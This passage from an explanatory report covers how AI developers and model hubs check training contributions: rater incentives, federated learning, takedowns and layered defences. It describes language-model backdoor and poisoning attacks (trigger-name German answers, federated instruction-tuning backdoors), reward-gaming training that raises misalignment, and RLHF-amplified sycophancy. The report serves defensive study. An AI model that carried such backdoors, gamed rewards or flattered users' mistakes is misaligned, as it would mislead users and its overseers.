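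The hub is the best place to scan for malicious code and wrong labels, because a single scan protects everyone who downloads the file. The hub can also repeat the scan when the file changes and compare uploads from different accounts. Behavioural probing takes more resources, so the hub could start with the most popular adapters, which account for nearly all downloads. Less popular files would still need scans for malicious code and wrong labels, since the five malicious models Düzgün found averaged fewer than 500 downloads.

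The hub's responsibility is clearest for apps that people use on its site without downloading anything. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* found almost no safeguards on the apps that Hugging Face hosts. The OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026) summarises tests in which seven of nine image-editing tools produced fake nude images without anyone having to bypass a safeguard. A hub can run the same tests itself without inspecting weights. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported an earlier case in which the hub removed some models, but not all, after journalists sent it links to them. Relying on complaints leaves the checking to outsiders and sometimes to the victims.

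Governments do little of this checking. 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (September 2026) reported that the US government's voluntary framework for safety checks before release doesn't cover open-source models.

Users have to test the final combination, because nobody else knows what they combined. They should run the merged model on their own tasks and on some harmful requests, then compare the results with those of the base model. Many hobbyists won't do this, so merging software could run a short test automatically. Organisations that use a merged model for important work have more reason to pay for a full audit.

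### Removing a model does not recall it

A hub that finds a harmful model can delete it, which stops new downloads from that page. Copies that people have already downloaded keep working, and a hub that records only the number of downloads can't notify the people who have those copies.

Deletion can also prompt people to make more copies. In May 2025, after pressure from payment processors, the model-sharing site Civitai banned models that imitate real people and gave uploaders short notice before removing the models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users organised on the chat service Discord to download the models and upload them to Hugging Face. The advance notice presumably helped them. For models that clearly break the rules, a hub would do better to block downloads first and hear the uploader's objections afterwards.

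Hubs could block exact copies of removed files by sharing the files' hashes. But converting a file to another format or rounding its weights changes the hash, even if the model behaves the same. The directions that Africa and colleagues measured are harder to disguise. Their age classifier's AUC was still 0.990 after they rounded the weights to 4 bits. Comparing such directions might therefore identify a removed adapter when someone uploads it again, although they did not test this.

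Merged models are harder to trace because they no longer contain the adapter as a separate file. If the base model is public and someone has merged only one adapter into it, an investigator can recover the change by subtraction, $W' - W = \lambda BA$, apart from rounding errors. With several adapters, subtraction gives only their sum. Anyone who has the harmful adapter and knows the strength at which it was applied can subtract it from the merged model. But if someone trained the model further after the merge, this may not remove everything the model learned from the adapter.

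If every merged model came with a list of its parts, a hub could find the models on its site that contain a removed adapter and warn people who visit their pages. The hub couldn't find private copies this way, or models whose uploaders left the adapter off the list.

Recall is least effective for models whose safeguards were openly removed. Even if every copy of an uncensored model were taken down, the original weights and tools such as Heretic would still be public, and anyone with enough computing power could make another. Takedowns still make uncensored models harder to get for people who lack the equipment or skill to make their own.

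## What contributors gain or lose by being honest

A hub that deletes a harmful adapter barely hurts the uploader, who can open another account the same day. But a company that catches a paid rater clicking at random can withhold a bonus or end the contract, which may make other raters more careful. Checks can therefore improve contributions before anyone sends them, but only if contributors caught cheating lose something.

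### When cheating doesn't pay

Suppose that a contributor gains $g$ by cheating, that a check catches cheats with probability $d$, and that those it catches lose $L$. A contributor who cares only about these amounts will be honest if

$$dL > g$$

A rater might save effort worth $12 by clicking at random through a batch of tasks. If the company catches 30 percent of such raters, each one caught has to lose more than $40 for honest work to be the better choice. The loss can include pay for the batch, a bonus, or future work.

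Checks also penalise honest contributors by mistake. If this happens with probability $f$, honesty carries an expected loss too, and the condition becomes

$$(d - f)L > g$$

If the company wrongly penalises 10 percent of honest raters, the loss in the example has to exceed $60. If it flags honest raters as often as cheats, no penalty is large enough. Very large penalties will also drive honest people away if the risk of being wrongly penalised makes the work worse than their other options.

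Where a check is placed affects what a dishonest contributor gains, how likely they are to be caught and what penalty they face. A company that screens ratings as they arrive knows who sent each one, so it can refuse to pay that person. It can also keep the rating out of training, so a saboteur who wants to influence the model gains nothing. A federated server can drop an update and exclude the client that sent it, unless secure aggregation hides which client that was.

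An audit of the finished model comes too late to deter a lazy rater, who already has the money. It can still thwart a saboteur if the company discards the model. But it rarely identifies who was responsible, because thousands of people may have contributed. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, point out that companies mix each rater's work with other people's ratings and AI-generated data, which makes it nearly impossible to judge one rater by the final model. On a hub, by contrast, an audit of an adapter identifies the account that uploaded it.

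### Golden questions and bonuses

Golden questions let a company measure individual raters. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simple contract in which every rater gets base pay and those who pass a hidden test also get a bonus. For example, the test might have ten golden questions with two possible answers each, and a pass mark of eight.

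| Rater | Accuracy on golden questions | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Careful on every task | 90% | 93% |
| Careful on half, guesses the rest | 70% | 38% |
| Guesses every time | 50% | 5.5% |
| Saboteur who recognises the golden questions | 100% | 100% |

Working carefully raises a guesser's chance of the bonus by 87.5 percentage points. If careful work costs the rater $7 in extra effort, a bonus of just over $8 makes it worthwhile. The bonus doesn't give the saboteur the same incentive, because they answer the golden questions correctly and the rest however they like.

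A longer test measures raters more accurately, but it also lets them judge more precisely how much effort they can safely save. With 100 golden questions and a pass mark of 80, the careful rater passes 99.9 percent of the time, and could guess on one task in eight and still pass about 93 percent of the time. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that as the test gets longer, raters who save effort in this way let it fall towards the level needed to reach the pass mark. The company therefore has to set the mark close to the quality it wants, so some good raters will fail by bad luck.

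The theory also suggests that the questions should have answers nearly everyone would accept and should look like ordinary tasks, so that raters treat them the same way. Liu, Cai and colleagues used a reward model to pick the comparisons with the clearest winners. On most of the six datasets they examined, the model agreed with human raters on more than 90 percent of the comparisons in the clearest tenth. The researchers recommend using between a few tens and a hundred questions, because a small set leaves the test open to attack.

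They tried this with 90 raters on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. Some golden questions were real comparisons, and others simply told raters what to do, such as select the first option. Raters who got every real comparison right were more accurate on the remaining tasks than those who got one wrong, and this gap was smaller for the instruction questions. Part of the gap for real comparisons may reflect skill rather than effort, since people who misjudge one comparison will probably misjudge others. Golden questions also have to be easy, so they are a poor test of how raters handle close calls, even though reversing close calls did the most damage in Wu's experiments.

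### Asking the same question twice

A company could instead have an expert re-rate some of each rater's work, but honest people disagree too often for this to be efficient. On three of the four preference datasets that Liu, Wang and colleagues studied, even an ideal expert would have to re-rate between 100 and 500 answers to judge one rater's attentiveness reliably. For a rater who produces 1,000 answers a week, that is 10% to 50% of the week's work, so the company might as well have experts do the rating.

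Liu, Wang and colleagues propose repeating some tasks and comparing the rater's two answers. If a rater pays attention to a share $\eta$ of tasks and guesses on the rest, the two answers will match with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

where $\delta$ allows for attentive people who change their minds. If $\delta$ is 0.1, a fully attentive rater is consistent 95 percent of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of tasks 86 percent of the time. Agreement with an expert is much less revealing. If attentive raters agree with the expert 63 percent of the time, as in the figure for HH-RLHF that Wu cites, those who guess on a fifth of tasks would agree about 60 percent of the time.

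The advantage depends on the assumption that careless raters guess at random. Repeated questions test attention well, but they don't reliably detect dishonesty, because a saboteur who always picks the worse answer is perfectly consistent, as is someone who always picks the longer one.

Liu, Wang and colleagues also compare a pass-or-fail bonus with pay that rises steadily with measured consistency. They calculate how far each falls short of what the company could achieve if it could see the rater's effort directly. With $n$ repeated questions, the shortfall shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ for the bonus and $1/n$ for rising pay. If these formulas held exactly for such small numbers, going from 25 questions to 100 would reduce the shortfall to about 42 percent of its earlier size with the bonus and to 25 percent with rising pay. Rising pay also gives a rater who is just above the pass mark a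 reason to keep trying.

### Paying raters for agreeing with each other

Peer prediction pays raters according to how their answers relate to other raters' answers, so it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The simplest version, output agreement, pays for every match. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) explains that this encourages raters to report whatever answer is most common.

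Suppose raters are paid for agreeing with each other, and two honest raters each call 90 percent of a chatbot's answers safe but agree only 86 percent of the time. Someone who calls every answer safe without reading it would match either of them 90 percent of the time, and so earn more than they do.

Correlated agreement corrects this by subtracting the matches that would occur anyway. It pays a rater for matching a peer on the same question and deducts for matching the peer's answer to a different question. Honest raters match 86 percent of the time on the same question and 82 percent on different questions, a difference of 4 percentage points. The rater who calls everything safe matches 90 percent of the time in both cases and earns nothing.

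Honesty maximises the average score under this method, but a bonus can remove the incentive to be honest. Another method, the peer truth serum, gives more points for matching another rater on a rare answer. In the example, a match on "unsafe" earns 10 points and a match on "safe" about 1.1. An honest rater averages 1.22 points per question, and someone who always gives the same answer averages 1. But if the company paid a bonus only for a score of 10 on a particular question, an honest rater would have a 3 percent chance of getting it, compared with 10 percent for one who always said "unsafe". Zhang, Pennock and colleagues suggest using the score as the rater's chance of winning a fixed prize. That restores the incentive to be honest, but it makes pay depend more on luck.

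Peer prediction also assumes that the other raters are honest. It gives no reward to a pharmacist who alone notices a dangerous dose, because no other rater's answer matches hers.

Raters who copy the same chatbot will agree with each other more than honest raters do. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapts correlated agreement to deal with this. The company has a chatbot answer the same questions, groups the questions by its answer, and compares raters' answers within each group. Raters then earn credit only for agreement that the chatbot's answers don't explain.

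The researchers tested the method on 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers, replacing some of the raters with simulated cheats. Some cheats copied GPT-4, some answered at random and others usually gave the most common answer. The method's average AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.65 to 0.70 for four older methods. On the least favourable tenth of cheat mixtures, the older methods scored 0.45 or lower, which is worse than guessing, while the new method scored up to 0.77.

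An AUC of 0.85 means that a randomly chosen cheat outscores a randomly chosen honest rater 15 percent of the time. That is good enough for deciding whose work to examine, but not for dismissing people. The method also works only if people agree with one another in ways that a chatbot doesn't predict. This was true of the five models in the study, the newest from 2024, but better models may predict people's choices more closely. The method also doesn't reliably catch raters who do the work and then deliberately blend their answers with a chatbot's.

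### Raters who care about the result

Bonuses do little to influence raters who care more about the chatbot's behaviour than about their pay. Such raters may exaggerate their opinions to move the result closer to what they want. Suppose five raters want a chatbot's level of caution to be 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The average is 5, but the rater who wants 7 can raise it to 7 by claiming to want 17. The median is also 5, and it stays there if that rater exaggerates.

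A method is strategyproof if no rater can get a better result by lying. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that two published methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof. With one of them, a single strategic rater can in the worst case make the resulting chatbot almost worthless to the group as a whole. In the paper's example, the rater does this by overstating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

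But Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ raters, any fully strategyproof method can end up with only $1/k$ of the total benefit that the best chatbot would provide, or a tenth with ten raters. The proof uses a classic voting theorem that a rule nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Following one rater can be terrible for the others, and both fixed options may be bad.

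This is a worst case, and the researchers propose a compromise for less extreme ones. Their method estimates each rater's preferences separately, takes the median for each feature of the chatbot's behaviour, and then chooses the behaviour that does best under cautious estimates. The most a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of ratings per person, so quadrupling the ratings halves it. The guaranteed quality of the result improves as more people take part, but only if each of them also supplies more ratings, because one part of the error bound grows with $k/\sqrt{n}$, where $k$ is the number of raters. If the number of raters doubles, each must supply four times as many ratings to keep that part constant.

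The guarantee also assumes that the developer can adjust each feature independently, for example by making the chatbot more cautious without making it more long-winded. This is unlikely to be true of real chatbots. The method suits a panel of regular raters much better than users who vote once or twice. A person with enough fake accounts could still move the median.

### Raters' use of AI and sabotage

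Companies already dismiss raters who let a chatbot do their work. In September, Cox (2026) reported in 404 Media's *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors working on OpenAI's models had been dismissed for this. One contractor called using AI the surest way to lose the work quickly, and another shared what they said was their termination letter. Mercor, which hires such contractors, told Cox that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

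Reviewers look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work. According to an internal document, they are not allowed to use AI detection software, which it calls unreliable, or to tell contractors what made them suspicious. Secret signs are harder for cheats to avoid, but also make it harder for wrongly accused contractors to defend themselves. Secrecy therefore strengthens the deterrent only if it raises the chance of catching cheats more than the chance of penalising honest contractors.

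A contractor who had worked for various AI companies also told Cox about sometimes choosing the worst answer to sabotage the models, and at other times choosing at random. This is one person's account, and the contractor didn't know how much difference it made among hundreds of other raters. But the $g$ of a rater who wants to do damage differs from that of one who wants to save time, and a lost bonus may not outweigh it.

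Researchers who hire crowdworkers face the same problem with fewer resources. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI-written ones. The share was 60 percent among those with more than five years' experience, so some of the less experienced researchers had probably missed them. According to earlier work cited in the paper, 30 to 40 percent of crowdworkers use AI to write text.

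Of the 44 researchers, about 39 percent rejected submissions, the same share blocked workers, 16 percent withheld payment and 30 percent took no action. Velutharambath and colleagues warn against penalising workers on unreliable signals, and the most common signals were writing style and speed. A preference rating is usually a single click with no writing style to examine, so a company that collects only ratings has even less evidence to judge workers by.

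### Accounts for sale

Dismissing contributors deters little if they can get another account. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people trade accounts on AI training platforms. Many of the accounts were for Outlier, which belongs to the data company Scale AI. Outlier pays according to local wages, so an account registered in Europe or North America is worth much more than one registered in India. Some owners lend their accounts to workers elsewhere and share the income. One Kenyan worker said a Canadian owner gave him half of it.

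A seller offered the reporters, for $70, an account that supposedly paid $35 an hour. At that price, a banned worker could return for the equivalent of two hours' pay, so a ban would be a very small penalty. But the price is doubtful, because the seller demanded more money and never delivered the account. Another trader complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it verifies every contributor's identity and investigates suspicious accounts.

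When workers trade accounts, the company no longer knows whose record it is looking at. One account's golden-question score may reflect several people's work, and two accounts that agree may belong to the same person, which undermines peer prediction. The ratings themselves can still be good, because a worker who pays for access has good reason to protect it. One worker told the reporters that accounts were suspended for poor work.

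### What monitoring costs workers

Companies can respond with stricter identity checks and closer monitoring, and honest workers have to put up with both. On 27 October 2026, the Vienna-based privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, the group says that Outlier subjects its more than 900,000 freelance workers to invasive tracking and biometric checks.

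According to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, the complaints allege that up to 19 trackers followed workers and recorded keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Researchers at the Paris collective DiPLab found that the recordings could be used to replay an entire work session. Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, adds that the complaints concern advertising tools from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook, repeated face checks, and workers' unanswered requests for their own data. Scale AI called the claims unfounded and said that Outlier discloses its practices to contributors and requires their consent. No regulator had ruled when Rijo's article appeared, the day after the filing.

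Some of this could help catch cheats. A face check makes an account harder to sell, and typing patterns may reveal that someone is pasting in a chatbot's text. Neither check requires sending data to an advertising company. If the allegations are true, workers lost privacy in a way that did nothing to improve the quality of the ratings.

Heavy monitoring may also discourage the people a company most wants to keep, such as doctors and programmers, who can find other work more easily than someone who depends on the platform. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* notes that the industry faces accusations of underpayment and wage theft. Low pay weakens deterrence because a worker dismissed from a badly paid job loses little. Raising pay gives cheats more to lose and, unlike surveillance, makes the job better for honest workers.

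### Free riding in shared training

In federated learning, the usual reward is the finished model, which every participant receives, so a hospital can free ride by contributing little or nothing. Suppose that preparing good data costs each of eight hospitals $30,000, and that each hospital's data makes the shared model worth $5,000 more to every hospital. A contribution is then worth $40,000 to the group but only $5,000 to the hospital that pays for it. A hospital that considers only its own finances will not prepare the data.

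The simplest free rider returns the model unchanged and claims to have trained it. If one of eight equally sized hospitals does this, the average update shrinks by an eighth but keeps the same direction. The other hospitals may not notice, because Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi proved in 2021 that, under certain conditions, training with free riders still leads to the same model as training with only the honest participants.

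A consortium can instead pay participants for what they add. The most direct measure is how much worse the model gets without a participant's data, but it undervalues data that resembles someone else's. Suppose either of two hospitals alone would raise the model's accuracy by 20 points, and both together raise it by 22. Removing either one lowers accuracy by only 2 points, so each gets credit for 2 although together they added 22.

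The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, credits each participant with the average improvement it brings across every order in which the participants could have joined. Here each hospital adds 20 points if it joins first and 2 if it joins second, so each gets credit for 11. An exact calculation requires a model for every possible group of participants, which means 255 models for eight hospitals and more than a million for twenty, so larger projects have to estimate the value.

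Whoever chooses the test data decides what counts as a contribution. A children's hospital will earn little if the test data comes only from adults, even though its young patients may be the reason it was invited to take part. A client that plants a backdoor will earn full pay, because the model still does well on ordinary inputs. Payment by measured contribution therefore discourages free riding much more than poisoning. This payment scheme also requires the server to evaluate each contribution separately, which secure aggregation prevents.

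Open networks have used a measure that takes less computation. In *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025), Lidin and colleagues describe Gauntlet, which pays participants according to how much their updates reduce the model's loss. They used it to train a 1.2-billion-parameter language model in a network that anyone could join. Gauntlet also checks for participants copying one another's work, since otherwise one person could do the computation once and collect payment several times.

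### Deposits and fake identities

An open network can require a deposit from each participant and keep it if the participant cheats, which is useful because it can't sue someone anonymous. Suppose that skipping a training step saves a participant $1, and that the network audits a tenth of all steps and catches 90 percent of the cheating in the steps it audits. Each skipped step then has a 9 percent chance of being caught, so the penalty must be more than about $11 per caught step to make cheating unprofitable.

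Deposits are a reasonable way to deter laziness, but the same arithmetic shows that they are weak protection against an attacker with a valuable target unless the network audits far more steps. Suppose a backdoor needs five poisoned steps and is worth $100,000 to the attacker. The network has about a 38 percent chance of catching at least one of those steps, so the deposit would have to exceed about $266,000 to deter the attack. That would exclude nearly everyone who trains on a home graphics card.

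Deposits also make false positives more serious. In the SENTINEL test where most of the flagged machines were honest, most of the confiscated money would have come from honest participants. A network should take a deposit only after someone has repeated the disputed work and confirmed the fault, and it can drop a suspicious update in the meantime.

Without deposits, a banned participant can return under another name. In 2002, Douceur called the use of many false identities a Sybil attack and argued that a system cannot fully prevent it without a trusted authority to vouch for identities. False identities weaken penalties because a ban can't hurt a participant more than starting again would. They also undermine any rule that needs an honest majority.

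Duplicate identities can distort even fair payment. If one of the two hospitals in the Shapley example registered twice with the same data, each of its identities would get 7 points. Its total would rise from 11 to 14, while the honest hospital's would fall from 11 to 8.

Requiring a deposit for every identity makes such tricks more expensive. So does an entry requirement like the eight data-centre GPUs in the Covenant-72B run, if the network can tell whether two participants are using the same machines. The network could also give newcomers little weight or pay until they have a record of good work. Seddik and colleagues' penalties for dishonest trainers would need a measure like these to work. Honest newcomers then bear part of the burden of other people's cheating. Friedman and Resnick showed in 2001 that some burden of this sort is hard to avoid wherever people can change their names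 freely.

Hospitals need measures such as deposits less. They can't easily pose as a second hospital, they sign contracts, and they usually hope to work together again. They may lose more by being excluded from the next project than by forfeiting any deposit.

### Reputation on public hubs

Most uploaders on a public hub leave no deposit and receive no pay that the hub could withhold, so they risk only their reputation, which consists mainly of a name, a history of uploads and download counts. A company that publishes base models could lose customers over one malicious file, so it has much more to lose than someone who opened an account last week.

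A good record doesn't guarantee good conduct either. An uploader can attract users with harmless models and then change the files, as in Düzgün's larger malware campaign. Reputation deters this only if the uploader expects to gain more from staying honest than from betraying users once. Download counts are also a poor measure of trust, since people can download a file that doesn't work or that nobody has checked.

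Penalties are mild even when a hub finds a violation. Hugging Face removed the GLM-5.3 hacking model, but its uploader still had another version on the site. Careless uploaders face almost no consequences. If an uploader lists the wrong base model for an adapter, users who notice will probably delete the adapter and try another, and the uploader may never find out.

A hub can do more by rewarding uploaders than by punishing them, because it controls what people see first. It could rank an adapter higher in search results if its settings match its description, its uploader has published the training data, and the current version has passed the hub's scans. Honest uploaders would reach more people for a few minutes' work, and those who ignored the requirements would lose visibility without anyone having to prove bad intent. Whenever a file changed, the hub would have to withdraw the higher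 ranking until it had scanned the new version. New accounts could earn the same ranking with a well-documented adapter, so the rule would not shut out beginners. However, a malicious uploader could also meet the requirements if the scans didn't detect the backdoor in their file.

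## How errors at one check affect the others

An error at one check can do more harm than having no check. For example, if a hub ranks adapters by their scan results, a backdoored file that the scans miss will appear higher in search results. Developers who use several checks hope that each will catch what the others miss, but this works less well the more often the checks fail on the same contributions.

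### What gets past three checks

Suppose a developer screens data, screens contributions when combining them and audits the finished model, and each check catches 80 percent of bad items. If the checks fail independently, 0.8 percent of the bad items get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If each later check catches only 20 percent of the bad items the data filter missed, 12.8 percent get through (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8), sixteen times as many.

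Suppose three quarters of the bad items are crude and every check catches all of them, while the rest are subtle and each check catches a fifth of those. Tested separately on an unfiltered batch, each of the three checks would catch 80 percent of the bad items. But the data filter removes all the crude items, so the later checks receive only subtle ones.

Poisoned contributions that pass one filter are also hard for the next to catch for other reasons. An attacker who can test contributions against a common filter will submit the ones that pass. Many checks also look for the same sign, an item that differs from the rest. A poisoned example that resembles its neighbours closely enough to pass a clustering filter may well produce an update that resembles other updates too.

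*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) makes the same point about methods for making AI systems safe. If ten methods each fail a tenth of the time, they all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but once in ten if they always fail together. The paper compares seven methods, including RLHF, and tentatively concludes that many share the same weaknesses. Its analysis is theoretical and doesn't cover the checks described here, but its advice to value methods that fail differently still applies. If a data filter catches 80 percent of bad items, adding a similar filter that catches 20 percent of the remainder leaves 16 percent of the original bad items. Adding an unrelated check that catches only 50 percent of bad items would instead leave 10 percent.

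Multiplying detection rates from separate papers will therefore usually make a set of checks look better than it is. A developer can get a more realistic figure by planting known bad items at the source in a trial run and counting how many get past every check.

### Honest clients with poisoned data

Checks on updates generally assume that most clients are honest. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, tested an attack in which every client was honest. Ten clients jointly fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion parameters, either Vicuna or Llama 2, to answer questions. The attacker controlled only some of the data the clients had collected. In that data, questions containing a trigger were paired with an answer the attacker had chosen.

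When the researchers poisoned 10 percent of every client's data, the attack success rate was between 93 and 99.5 percent in all eight combinations of model, dataset and trigger. With only 2 percent poisoned, the rate was still above 70 percent, and accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed. In another test, they poisoned 10 percent of the data of only some clients. The attack success rate was below 1 percent when one client in ten was affected and above 60 percent when four were.

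They then tried three defences on the server. Krum and FreqFed kept the attack success rate near zero as long as affected clients were a minority, and lowered accuracy by one or two points on average. FoundationFL, which adds artificial updates before applying a rule such as the median, let the rate rise even when affected clients were a minority. All three failed once affected clients were the majority.

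The defences failed because they need most updates to be clean, which isn't guaranteed even when most clients are honest. An honest client that misses the poison in its own data still sends an update that pushes the model slightly towards the backdoor. If most clients do this, the few with clean data stand out instead.

Even a small share of poisoned examples can affect many clients. If 1 percent of all examples are poisoned and each client holds 100 randomly assigned examples, 63 percent of clients have at least one poisoned example. A filter at the source that catches 80 percent of the poisoned examples reduces that to 18 percent. With 1,000 examples per client, the same filter would leave 86 percent of clients affected, although one or two poisoned examples in a thousand may do little harm.

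To explain how thinly spread poison adds up, Zhao and colleagues measure what they call the backdoor signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{BSNR} = \frac{\lVert P(\Delta)\rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta - P(\Delta)\rVert^2}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the combined update and $P(\Delta)$ is the part of it that points in the backdoor's direction. The researchers estimate this direction in each round by subtracting the average update of the clean clients from the average update of the affected clients. If the part in the backdoor's direction has length 3 and the rest has length 10, the ratio is $3^2/10^2$, or 0.09. The affected clients' updates all have a part in this direction, so averaging keeps what they share and partly cancels the differences between individual clients.

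As the share of affected clients increased, the highest ratio in a training run rose until about half the clients were affected, then fell. The researchers attribute the fall to the measurement, because the backdoor's direction is hard to identify when few clean clients remain. An operator couldn't use this ratio as a detector, since calculating it requires knowing which clients are affected.

The ratio also changed during each run, rising quickly, peaking and then falling. It fell because affected clients have little to add once the model has learned the backdoor, so their updates look like everyone else's. A server that begins comparing updates halfway through training may therefore find nothing wrong.

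These experiments used models from 2023 and ten clients with similar data, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. In the ProtegoFed tests by Zhao and colleagues, where clients filtered their data separately, removing 49 percent of the poison lowered the attack success rate only from 99.8 to 86.3 percent. Removing 79 percent, with a different model and attack, lowered it from 91.2 to 22 percent. An imperfect source filter can still help, but removing half the poison may achieve very little.

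### Reference data that isn't clean

Many checks compare suspect items with a set of examples the developer believes are clean. If an earlier filter let poison into that set, the later check treats the poison as normal. Zeng and colleagues tested five defences first with a clean reference set and then with a few bad examples in it.

| Defence and measure | Bad examples in the reference set | Clean set | Contaminated set |
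|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector: share of poisoned images caught | 1 of 100 | 99.95% | 3.11% |
| MNTD: AUC for recognising backdoored models | 10 of 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.628 |
| Neural Cleanse: attack success rate after repair | 30 of 1,000 | 18.8% | 62.7% |
| I-BAU: attack success rate after repair | 8 of 1,000 | 12.6% | 81.8% |
| MW-Net: accuracy despite wrong labels in training | 20 of 100 | 91.2% | 81.8% |

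The frequency detector did far worse than guessing after a single poisoned image got into its reference set, presumably because it learned to treat the attacker's mark as a feature of clean images. Neural Cleanse and I-BAU still lowered the attack success rate somewhat from the 97.4 percent measured without any repair.

If half a percent of a dataset is still poisoned after the source filter, a random sample of 100 images has a 39 percent chance of containing at least one poisoned image, and a single one is easy to overlook. If a developer takes the reference set for a later check from this filtered data, that check can miss the same kind of poisoning that the filter missed. It is safer to take the reference examples from a separate source and examine each one.

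The same weakness affects other checks that need a trusted starting point. FLTrust relies on the server's own data, Lelle's weight scan on adapters known to be clean, and SENTINEL on a warm-up period with honest machines. SAGE, by Han and colleagues, is less exposed because it uses confirmed poisoned examples as well as clean ones. A poisoned image that the inspector recognises therefore becomes useful evidence, though one it misses would still mislead the filter.

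### When clean data strengthens the poison

A developer might test each contributor's data separately by training a small model on it and looking for bad behaviour. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that poisoned data can pass this test and still create a backdoor once the developer adds clean data from elsewhere.

In the main experiment, the poisoned data consisted of 5,000 lists of numbers from a model instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, but every prompt included the name Michael. After fine-tuning on these lists alone, Qwen3-8B never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the same model had written without the German instruction, for users with other names or none. After training on the mixture, Qwen3-8B answered in German 72 percent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael,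 and never otherwise.

Longer training on the poisoned lists alone had no such effect, and training on twenty times as many poisoned lists produced German answers at most 4 percent of the time. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect was strongest when 30 percent were poisoned and disappeared when all or none were.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists remove an ambiguity. In the poisoned data, the name and the number task always occur together, so the model could link German to either. Training favours the task, because that takes a smaller change to the model. The clean lists contain the task without the tendency towards German, which leaves the name as the explanation. A simple regression model gives the share of the trait that the trained model will show when the trigger is present:

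$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

$n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned task, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, and $c$ is much larger. With the paper's illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, $L$ is 3 percent with 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76 percent when 100,000 closely matching clean examples are added. If the clean data is unrelated, $L$ stays at 3 percent. This matches the experiments, in which replacing the clean lists with general instruction data produced no German. The formula doesn't explain why a smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, could learn the trait from about 50,000 poisoned examples without any clean data.

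The researchers found a weaker version of the effect that is more worrying because a standard safety test would have shown almost no sign of it. They trained Qwen3-8B on answers that gamed the grading of a task, under instructions that asked for this. Under those instructions, 6.7 percent of the model's answers to other questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3 percent before training. When four fifths of the training examples were clean, the rate reached 15.7 percent under the same instructions but was 4.5 percent under ordinary ones.

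Adding clean data doesn't usually make poisoned data more effective. It made little difference to the backdoors Souly and colleagues studied, and in some other experiments it weakened or prevented the attack. Clarke and colleagues worked mainly with two small models and poisoned data they had made themselves, and did not test pretraining. Still, a developer can't certify one contributor's data as harmless by testing it alone. A better test would mix it with the kind of clean data the real training run will use.

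Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing features that identify an example's source, such as tags or templates, before mixing data, though they have not tested this. Developers who do this should still record each example's supplier in case they later need to trace a fault.

### Errors that reinforcement learning amplifies

When a check on ratings misses a bias, the reward model learns it. Reinforcement learning can then make the bias much stronger by favouring answers that the reward model scores too highly.

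Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this for chatbots that agree with users' mistakes. In the simplest case, the reward model gives every answer that agrees with a mistake $\delta$ points more than every answer that corrects it. Ideal training then changes the odds of agreement as follows:

$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{agree})}{P_{\text{after}}(\text{correct})} = e^{\kappa\delta}\;\frac{P_{\text{before}}(\text{agree})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{correct})}$$

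The number $\kappa$ represents how hard training pushes the chatbot towards high scores. Suppose that the chatbot agrees with a mistake 20 percent of the time before this training and that $\delta$ is 1. Afterwards, it will agree 40 percent of the time if $\kappa$ is 1 and 83 percent if $\kappa$ is 3, even though the raters' bias is the same in both cases. The amplification is smallest when the chatbot almost never agrees with mistakes before training.

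To see how common such gaps are, the researchers took a set of questions in which the user was wrong and had a language model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on 30 to 40 percent of the questions. The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the chatbot agree with mistakes more often on the questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and less often on the others.

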